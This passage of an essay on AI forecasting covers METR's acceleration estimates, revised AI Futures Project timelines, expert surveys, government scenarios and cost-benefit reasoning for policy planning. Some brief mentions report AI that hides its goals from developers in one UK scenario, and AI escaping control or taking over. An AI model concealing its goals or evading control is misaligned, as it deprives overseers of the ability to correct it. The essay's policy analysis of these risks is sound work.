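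This evidence is relevant because research tasks inside an AI company are what would drive the feedback loop. If AI is much worse at these tasks than at benchmarks, R is rising more slowly than the benchmark scores suggest. METR accepts part of the criticism. It limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the AECI's focus on checkable work may have led it to overestimate the acceleration.

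But Naam's comparison doesn't rule out acceleration, because progress can speed up and still be slower than *AI 2027* predicted. To test for acceleration, he would need to compare OpenAI's recent progress on real tasks with its earlier progress on the same kind of tasks, and four months is a short period for that.

Naam also says he uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied, because it hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI has. OpenAI could be progressing steadily while Anthropic accelerates, especially if the two use AI differently in their research.

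AI research may also be easier to measure than most work, because a researcher who wants a model to train faster or make fewer prediction errors can test whether a change has helped. AI that is good only at tasks with a clear score could therefore speed up much of its own development, even if it remained bad at office work. Naam could reply that somebody still has to choose which experiments are worth running, and the 45% calculation suggests how much that could slow progress.

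Better data from Anthropic would help settle whether AI progress is speeding up. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress in the coming weeks, including how it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic also published how often its models succeed at real research tasks, and how that has changed since 2025, Naam and METR could finally base their arguments on the same measure.

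## How uncertain the dates and outcomes are

The claim that nobody knows where AI is heading covers several kinds of uncertainty. One person may find many different years plausible for the arrival of advanced AI. Two people may favour different years, or have different kinds of AI in mind when they name a year. Naam and METR, for example, could agree on how fast AI is improving and still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. People who agree about both the kind of AI and the year may still expect very different societies to follow.

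### One person's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the best-known people to expect advanced AI soon. The philosopher Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's forecast in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay. The forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher threshold than advanced AI. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

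The most likely year comes before the median because this kind of AI could arrive decades after 2027 but not much before it. Ord divides the forecast into American presidential terms and gets a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

Ord's forecast is broader. It is for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. The two medians are eight years apart, but each man's interval covers more than two decades.

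A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose one forecaster expects advanced AI in 2030 on average and another in 2040, and each has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of eight years. Someone who trusts them equally should expect 2035, with a variance of

8² + 5² = 89

The 8² is the uncertainty within each forecast, and the 5² comes from the forecasters' disagreement, since each expects a date five years from 2035. The combined standard deviation is √89, or about 9.4 years. If she found out which forecaster was better informed, it would fall only to eight years. Real forecasts are lopsided, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they support Ord's view that people argue too much about whether timelines are short or long, because most of the uncertainty would remain even if that argument were settled.

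### Disagreement between forecasters

According to Forethought, Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. He and his two Mechanize co-founders have argued that AI's future is already written, so he is much surer that AI will automate these jobs than that it will do so soon. Amodei, by contrast, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027.

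Forecasters also disagree in large surveys. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). It covered a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

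The 2050 median applies only if AGI arrives this century, which is given an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%, so the median without that condition would be later.

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts got similar dates when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. Ord points out that the individual answers varied wildly.

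The website Metaculus combines forecasts from members of the public. In early 2026, the combined forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*, which isn't a strong source. By late July, the site's median had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median | Spread or condition |
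|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 | 25% by 2029, in early 2026 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Only if AGI arrives before 2100 |
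| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |

None of these groups is an obvious authority. Amodei has seen models that the public hasn't, but he also runs a company that benefits from excitement about AI. FRI's panel is more independent, but the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

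### What has to arrive

Some of the disagreement in the table comes from differences in the second column. In July 2026, the median forecast on another Metaculus question, about "weakly general AI", was August 2028, four years earlier than the median for the first general AI system. About the same number of people answered each question. The later milestone is harder because, among other things, the AI must be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a model car.

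Small changes in wording can matter even more. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap, far larger than the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil, comes from how people answer questionnaires rather than from anything about AI.

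Even a carefully worded threshold may become less clear as AI approaches it. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see that the path goes into the cloud, but once in the mist they can't say exactly when they entered it. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the best AI should already count as AGI. Ord would set the threshold higher but agrees that the matter is debatable.

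"Timeline" can also refer to the date of an event that AI causes. TheZvi lists several, including the first effects on the physical world, the point after which people can no longer change what happens, and the day when everyone is dead. A forecaster who expects superhuman AI in 2028 and a decade of slow adoption could give two very different dates, depending on which event the question is about.

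The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, tries to avoid this confusion by defining three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

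These definitions are fairly precise, although the first two depend on choices that no company is likely to face in exactly that form.

### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. Lifland put the doubling time at 4.5 months.

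Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. With time horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The revision depended on his judgement of how good one model was, which another forecaster could reasonably dispute.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were less happy with time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any does. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from uplift, since an uplift of one means AI gives no help, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the remainder doubles every six months, the remainder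 grows from 0.5 to 2 in a year, which makes uplift 3. The new method shortened their timelines only slightly.

METR's report on Anthropic then moved the forecasts much earlier. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It gave chances of between 35% and 65% that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. According to TheZvi, Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

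Lifland and colleagues take METR's findings to mean that AI is making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. So they ran the model again and kept only the simulations in which the speedup reached 1.7 by then. In those simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, because that implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

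The dates are close together, but they aren't independent. Several methods use METR's estimate or other evidence from Anthropic, so if the acceleration is smaller than that evidence suggests, their dates could all be too early. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence, and METR says that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also don't know why their model was wrong. They published quickly and accept that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

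Other forecasters responded differently. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. TheZvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting and says they should have changed their minds months earlier, since AI companies had already described similar acceleration. That month, Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data on real work.

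The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, so in the notation of the first section it is P(arrival | no slowdown), not P(arrival). Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 60% if nobody intervenes, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Lifland and colleagues are asking people to pause or slow down, and a reader who quotes the 60% as the overall chance has assumed that people won't do so.

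### How earlier forecasts fared

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of advanced AI, because the predicted dates haven't passed or people disagree about whether it has arrived. But researchers can check forecasters' predictions about intermediate developments.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April, describes how AI might progress until the end of 2027. In its scenario, AI moves from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, so the title was not the firm prediction many readers took it for. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. He suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about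 a 20% chance that events would move even faster.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they considered that a worse measure. In July, as more data came in, they raised their main estimate from about 65% to about 75%.

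At 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Progress was therefore about a quarter to a third slower than the scenario predicted. That is a good result for such a detailed forecast, but it is less convincing because the forecasters graded themselves.

The average combines very different results. In a dispute on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that, by the graders' own estimate, AI's uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted for that date. The 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the graders replied that the revenue of leading AI companies, which had been at 80% of its predicted level, had since risen above it.

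By November, the AI Futures Project thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Either that contribution rose very quickly during 2026, or some of these estimates, which come from different evidence, are badly wrong, and both explanations are plausible.

An older forecast underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need and when somebody would be able to afford it, and her median date was around 2050. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Alexander, who says she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to improvements of about 4 times and 240 times.

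One bad input can therefore ruin a careful forecast, and this one is still poorly known, as Whitfill and colleagues' wide confidence interval shows.

The boldest predictions from the industry have usually been too early. According to TechBullion, Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", which Amodei describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but restated it in testable terms and judged it unlikely to come true.

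Outsiders have more often been too pessimistic about the pace of progress. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters put AGI about 50 years away, and they have since cut that by more than 40 years. Such a large revision suggests that their earlier forecast was poor, but it doesn't prove that the new one is better, because forecasters who react to the same impressive models can all become too optimistic.

### Whether uncertainty is growing

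In The Technium's *Our Uncertain Uncertainties*, Kelly, who argued that inventions are inevitable, takes seriously the possibility that uncertainty will grow even as AI improves and more evidence comes in. Many people expect to know by 2029 whether developers can keep improving AI by making it larger and how it affects employment. Kelly imagines that AI keeps advancing but that each advance "only expands our ignorance", because it is new in a way that the old questions didn't anticipate. Economists, for example, would have to change how they measure employment before they could say whether AI had reduced it. He thinks this uncertainty could last for 10 to 15 years.

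Kelly is not predicting this and hopes it won't happen. He lists ten signs that it had happened, including public disagreement among leading researchers over whether AGI is here. The *Nature* article suggests that this disagreement has already begun. Some of the other signs would be weak evidence, because people might become more anxious or marry later for reasons unrelated to AI.

His argument is hard to accept when the question stays the same, because a consistent forecaster should expect her variance to fall or stay the same on average, across the news she might receive. A surprise can still make her less certain. If she gives a 10% chance to 2028 and a 90% chance to 2040, the standard deviation is 3.6 years. If news from Anthropic then persuades her that both dates are equally likely, it rises to six years. But if that news had never come, she would have become slightly surer of 2040.

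The range of predicted arrival dates probably spans fewer years than it did in 2020, when a typical guess was 50 years away. But the range is still very wide in relative terms, because the far end of Ord's 80% interval is 33 times as far away as the near end.

Kelly's argument works better if the questions change, because we can then know more about AI than we did in 2025 and still face more open questions about it. In July 2025 nobody knew when AI would solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. By September 2026 it had done so, and people now want to know which jobs such an AI can do and whether anyone should trust it to work alone.

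### How a faster pace changes the range

When progress speeds up, uncertainty about capability can grow while uncertainty about dates shrinks. Suppose that the time horizon doubles every four months or every seven, and we don't know which. Then suppose that AI research speeds up and both doubling times halve:

| Possible doubling times | Growth in two years | Ratio between them | Time for ten doublings | Gap |
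|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 7 months | 64 or 11 times | About 6 | 40 or 70 months | 30 months |
| 2 or 3.5 months | 4,096 or 116 times | About 35 | 20 or 35 months | 15 months |

If the doubling time is either *a* or a longer *b*, the two possible capabilities after time T differ by a factor of 2^(T/*a* − T/*b*), and the two possible dates of the *n*th doubling differ by *n* × (*b* − *a*). Halving both doubling times squares the factor and halves the gap between the dates.

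Starting from a time horizon of 16 hours, the slower case in the first row reaches about a month of human work after two years, and the faster case reaches about half a year. In the second row, the two cases reach about 11 months and 33 years. The date when AI will pass a given threshold is therefore less uncertain in the second row than in the first, but what AI will be able to do in two years is much more uncertain.

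This assumes that we know how much progress has sped up, but METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times. If we divide the seven-month doubling time by 1.3 and the four-month one by 3, ten doublings take between 13 and 54 months. That gap of 41 months is wider than the original 30. So acceleration narrows the range of dates only if we know its size fairly well.

### Different societies with the same AI

Even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would leave a lot uncertain. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separates AI's capabilities from what happens around them. British officials wrote the scenarios so that departments could test their policies against several futures.

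Their method dates from 2023. More than 70 experts helped to choose five factors that seemed both important and highly uncertain, and the officials defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. After they removed the incoherent ones, 13 remained, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition the officials made job losses a separate factor, so there are now six: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. They score each from 1 to 5.

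The new edition has five scenarios, but only three levels of capability:

| Scenario | What AI can do | What happens around it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, few job losses, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | The same | Wider adoption, considerable job losses, widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and many new jobs appear |
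| Transformation Economy | The same | Companies remove people from most tasks, and profits go mainly overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, neglected safety, and AI systems that hide their goals |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, which still means AI substantially better than today's. But Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2, mainly because in Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the ones companies keep to themselves. Criminals can use the downloadable models, but small countries and businesses also depend less on American suppliers.

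The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do, because officials are supposed to add that themselves. Other governments' choices still matter a great deal. In Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on safety standards, while in Take-Off the United States and China race each other. Politics can also affect capability. Progress slows after 2028 in the first two scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, the causes are shortages of computing power and data and the limits of current designs. In Open Frontier, the cause is a geopolitical conflict that disrupts the supply of chips.

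The pairs are useful because they hold capability constant, but the officials generally assume that better AI leads to more adoption, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The set therefore leaves out very capable AI that few people use because it is restricted or the public distrusts it, although the officials say this could happen.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes more possible futures, with five scenarios and two endings for each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one developer dominates.

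To build them, CFG started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It reduced these to nine yes-or-no questions that were as independent as possible. One is whether AI can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict powerful models. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten types.

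Several of the nine questions are directly about policy, such as whether governments sign that agreement or launch rival national projects. In the Big AI scenario, for example, a crisis over faked videos pushes the United States towards restricting open models, and a few companies gain control of the market. The outcome would be different under a different law, even if the AI were equally good.

CFG's endings isolate the effect of policy less cleanly than the British pairs do. In its Plateau scenario, progress stalls and the leading company tries one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, share prices collapse, and people gradually get used to cheap, modest AI. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. The endings first diverge because of how well the technology works. Choices matter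 later, when the rival publishes its model and governments ignore calls for regulation.

Part of CFG's Plateau scenario has proved wrong. The scenario, finished in April 2025, described progress levelling off by late 2026 for lack of data and money. But the ECI kept rising in 2026, and the largest technology companies planned to spend far more than the year before. A plateau could still come later, as it does in the two slower British scenarios.

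The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, gives a similar range. It says that by 2030 progress could plausibly have slowed or levelled off, continued at its current rate, or accelerated dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

### Why scenarios are not probabilities

CFG didn't choose its five scenarios by how likely they were, so it makes no sense to give each a 20% chance, or to feel reassured if only one ends in disaster. For example, CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse matters more to policymakers. It says explicitly that this combination is not unlikely.

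Probabilities are also only guaranteed to add up to 100% if the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of several of its scenarios or to move from one to another, so their probabilities would not need to add up to 100%. It did not estimate how likely each scenario is.

Adding names, dates and a sequence of events to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario contains ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). This is why *AI 2027* could get many things right and still have had little chance of happening as described.

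Forecasters can assign probabilities to precisely defined parts of a scenario. The capability level in Take-Off is nearly the same as the threshold in Kokotajlo's forecast, so his median of 2030 implies about a 50% chance of reaching it by then. FRI's median expert expects a somewhat different kind of AI around 2050, if it arrives this century, and would presumably give a much lower figure. Both should give the whole Take-Off story a lower probability than the capability level alone, because the story also requires an arms race and AI systems that hide their goals from their developers.

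## What each claim changes in planning

A health ministry that wants to protect hospitals from AI-run cyberattacks has to set its budget now, even though forecasters may disagree for years. Each of the four claims affects a different part of its plan. If somebody will build AI that can run such attacks no matter what anyone does, the ministry can't rely on prevention. The record of progress helps it judge how capable attackers will be by the time new defences are working. If progress is accelerating, the ministry has to order those defences earlier. Because nobody knows when such AI will arrive, it also has to decide how much to spend on protection it may not need for a decade.

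| Claim | Decision it bears on | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival is inevitable | Whether to attempt prevention | Giving up on delay and preparation too |
| AI is improving | What level of capability to prepare for | Concluding that no policy can keep up |
| The improvement is speeding up | How early to act | Seeing no hurry if the pace is steady |
| Dates and outcomes are unknown | How widely to hedge | Waiting until somebody knows |

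Whether prevention is worth attempting depends partly on who would attempt it. A health ministry can't stop anyone from training a model, but a group of governments that controls the supply of chips perhaps could. Prevention can also be worth attempting when it will probably fail. If a campaign for a treaty costs 5 and has a one-in-ten chance of avoiding losses of 100, its expected benefit is 10, twice its cost. Someone who is sure that nobody can prevent advanced AI has more reason to prepare for it.

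Fast progress is a good argument against rules that depend on today's technology. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. A rule that applied only to models above a fixed size could also become obsolete, but a rule that makes companies report serious accidents would still work if models became ten times as capable. Winter and Bullock also warn against preparing for too little progress. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

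In his Forethought essay, Ord argues against waiting for certainty about AI timelines, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only crude responses are left. He also expects many government ministers to choose whichever credible date they like best. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider it credible that it won't.

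### When preparing pays

A small calculation shows how much, or how little, a planner needs to know. The costs are invented. Suppose that preparing for the early arrival of advanced AI costs 10, whether or not it comes early. If it does, people lose 100 if they are unprepared and 30 if they are prepared. If it comes late, they have time to adjust and lose nothing. Let *p* be the probability of early arrival. Then

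- not preparing costs 100*p* on average
- preparing costs 10 + 30*p*

Preparing is cheaper when 70*p* is greater than 10, which means when early arrival is likelier than 1 in 7, or about 14%.

Ord put the chance of arrival within five years at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put the chance of arrival in the current presidential term at 28%. At 20%, the average loss is 16 with preparation and 20 without it. At 28%, it is 18.4 with preparation and 28 without it. Both men should therefore prepare, even though they have different kinds of AI and different periods in mind. Further argument about which of them is right would not change this decision.

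Different costs could change it. The general rule is that preparing pays when *p* is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the losses it avoids:

| Change to the example | Preparing pays above | At 20% | At 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | Prepare | Prepare |
| Preparing costs 16 | 23% | Don't | Prepare |
| Preparing costs 25 | 36% | Don't | Don't |
| Prepared people still lose 60 | 25% | Don't | Prepare |
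| All losses are ten times as large | 1.4% | Prepare | Prepare |

The forecast also matters when people can choose how much to spend. If preparation would avoid losses of 70, it is worth spending up to 14 on it when the probability is 20%, 19.6 at 28% and 35 at 50%. So the more alarming forecasts of November 2026 could justify a bigger budget even for somebody who had already decided to prepare.

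Waiting for a warning is a third choice, and it can be the best one. If the warning always comes in time, is never false, and leaves people able to prepare just as well for the same 10, waiting costs 40 if AI arrives early and nothing if it doesn't. At a 20% chance of early arrival, the average cost is 8, half that of preparing now. If the warning comes too late with probability *q*, the average cost of waiting rises to *p* × (40 + 60*q*). Preparing now is then better only if *q* is above 67% for a forecaster at 20%, or above 43% for one at 28%. If *q* is 50%, the two forecasters should act differently after all, with the one at 20% waiting and the one at 28% preparing now.

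Ord's view that the uncertainty will last until the end amounts to saying that *q* is high. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), writing that it is too late to buy home insurance once smoke is creeping under the kitchen door. This argument for preparing early is convincing for hospital computers, which take years to replace, but less so for measures a government can take in a few hours.

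Narayanan and Kapoor reject this sort of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that the probabilities of AI risks have no sound basis. A car insurer can count past accidents and a poker player has an exact model of the game, but AI forecasters have no such record or model. They rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are also uncertain, and could even be the opposite of what was intended.

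This is a serious objection to any calculation that depends on whether a probability is 20% or 21%. In the example above, planners only have to judge that early arrival is more likely than 1 in 7, and someone who refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide whether to spend the 10. But Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly discussing catastrophes, where their objection is much stronger because the estimates do vary that widely.

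### How early to start

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would happen if a century of technological progress took only ten years. If everything sped up equally, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days, would have been over in 31 hours. But people don't think ten times faster when technology advances ten times faster, and elections and treaty negotiations still take as long as before. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

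Planners can usefully compare how long a response takes with how long capability takes to double. If a rule takes L months to enact and capability doubles every D months, legislators have to start L/D doublings before AI reaches the level that worries them. If a rule takes 18 months and capability doubles every six, they have to start three doublings ahead, when AI is at an eighth of that level. If capability doubles every three months, they have to start six doublings ahead, when AI is at a sixty-fourth of that level and the danger will seem remote to most voters.

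Suppose the level that worries legislators is a time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. They would have to start when the time horizon reaches 250 hours under the slower doubling, or about 31 hours under the faster one. Both figures exceed the 16 hours METR can reliably measure with its current tasks, so anyone who wants to use the time horizon this way has to pay for longer tests first.

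If legislators misjudge the pace, a rule can come too late or too early. Suppose they start three doublings ahead and progress then doubles in speed. AI reaches the dangerous level after nine months, and the rule arrives nine months later, when AI is at eight times that level. If they start six doublings ahead and capability goes on doubling every six months, the rule is ready 18 months early, and companies may spend those months complying with it for no benefit. Which mistake is worse depends on the rule. Requiring accident reports too early does little harm, but banning a useful product too early does more.

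If Naam is right that AI progress is fast without accelerating, the legislators still have to begin three doublings ahead, but they can be more confident that three is the right number.

Governments can also shorten the time they take to respond. Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI point out that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and write suitable legal powers. Under the strategy they call radical optionality, governments would do this now but hold off on heavy regulation until they know they need it. If this preparation cut the time for a new rule from 18 months to three, legislators could start just one doubling ahead, even at the faster pace.

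Taxpayers would bear the cost, and Winter and Bullock think governments should accept an almost unlimited bill. They say that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would be justified "a thousand times over". That would require a benefit 20,000 times the cost, compared with seven times in the example above. Getting a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution right might be worth that much, but that doesn't mean any single measure would secure a noticeable share of the benefit. The same reasoning would justify two rival programmes that hired the same few experts away from each other. Governments have good enough reason to build capacity without this argument, since testing laboratories and skilled inspectors are cheap compared with most things they buy.

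### Commitments that wait for a trigger

Legislators can avoid some of the delay by agreeing in advance what will happen if AI reaches a stated level. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a "trigger point" for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half of machine learning researchers' work. They fear that otherwise each advance will look modest and people will never agree that anything serious has begun. They also suggest "if... then" agreements about resources in space, which would take effect only if an intelligence explosion had started or the space economy had grown to 1% of the Earth's.

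Such commitments can appeal to people who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2050 gives up little by accepting strict rules for it, because she doesn't expect them to apply for decades, while someone who expects it in 2028 gets the protection she wants.

Rivals may also find it easier to agree before they know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. After winning, a country would have no reason to make such a deal and might have little reason to keep one it had already made. The promise would therefore need a means of enforcement, and nobody has built one yet.

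The other weakness of a triggered commitment is the measurement. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was just below the company's own threshold, but the top of the interval was well above it. The people who write a commitment therefore have to say in advance how sure they need to be that the threshold has been crossed. Using the top of the interval produces more false alarms, but it makes sense when responding late would be much worse than responding early. They should also assign the measurement to someone other than the company that would have to stop work.

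### Hedging between early and late arrival

Ord recommends planning for the whole range of dates. He uses "hedging" to mean putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little hedging. He suspects that AI safety specialists have the opposite problem and are close to betting on early arrival, although he admits he can't see everything they are working on.

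If advanced AI comes in, say, 2035, the world will have changed, and a bet on early arrival could go wrong. Ord points out that different companies might be leading by then, perhaps because a financial bubble had burst. American limits on chip exports might have led China to build a better chip industry of its own. Amodei's plan to slow down while keeping advanced chips from China could therefore work if advanced AI arrives in 2028 but backfire if it arrives in 2035. Ord advises people who take later dates seriously to be less attached to plans that depend on today's companies and governments, and to avoid claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

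Later dates also favour slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. When Ord met Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. One success is little evidence of how often slow projects work, but a person who planned only for the next three years would have missed this opportunity.

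Ord estimates how much the chance of transformative AI arriving early should count against such a project. A book takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first and makes the book useless, the book's expected value falls to 80% of what it would otherwise be. A project that was 1.5 times as valuable as the best quick alternative would still be 1.2 times as valuable. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for early arrival.

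The same five-year project is worth much less on Kokotajlo's forecast. His median was 2030, so a project begun in early 2026 would keep less than half its value, and the one that was 1.5 times as good would fall below 0.75. The two forecasts lead to the same decision about preparing for early arrival but to different decisions about starting a book. People choosing between slow and quick projects therefore have more reason to argue about timelines than people deciding only whether to prepare.

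### Resilience and better information

Narayanan and Kapoor expect experts to go on disagreeing about AI, so they look for policies that help whichever side is right. They recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. The measures they list include early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be no more dangerous than earlier technologies.

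Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce the uncertainty. Researchers know little about how criminals use AI, for example, because the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports. Governments could pay for better research and require companies to report failures. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging every AI policy partly by how much people would learn from it. They also favour joint studies by researchers who disagree, which might at least clarify what the disagreement is about.

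Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is harder to follow where the two dangers call for opposite policies. If the main danger is a superintelligence that escapes control, letting only a few companies build powerful models helps, because governments can watch them. If the main danger is people misusing ordinary AI, the same policy concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed to flaws in the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make AI widely available, and say governments should do so cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so open release is the hardest part of their strategy to reverse, even though the strategy depends on being able to adapt.

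Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) applies this approach to particular threats. Against cyberattacks, they want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, and rewards for people who report them. Against biological attacks, they want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, which would also catch a terrorist who had never used AI.

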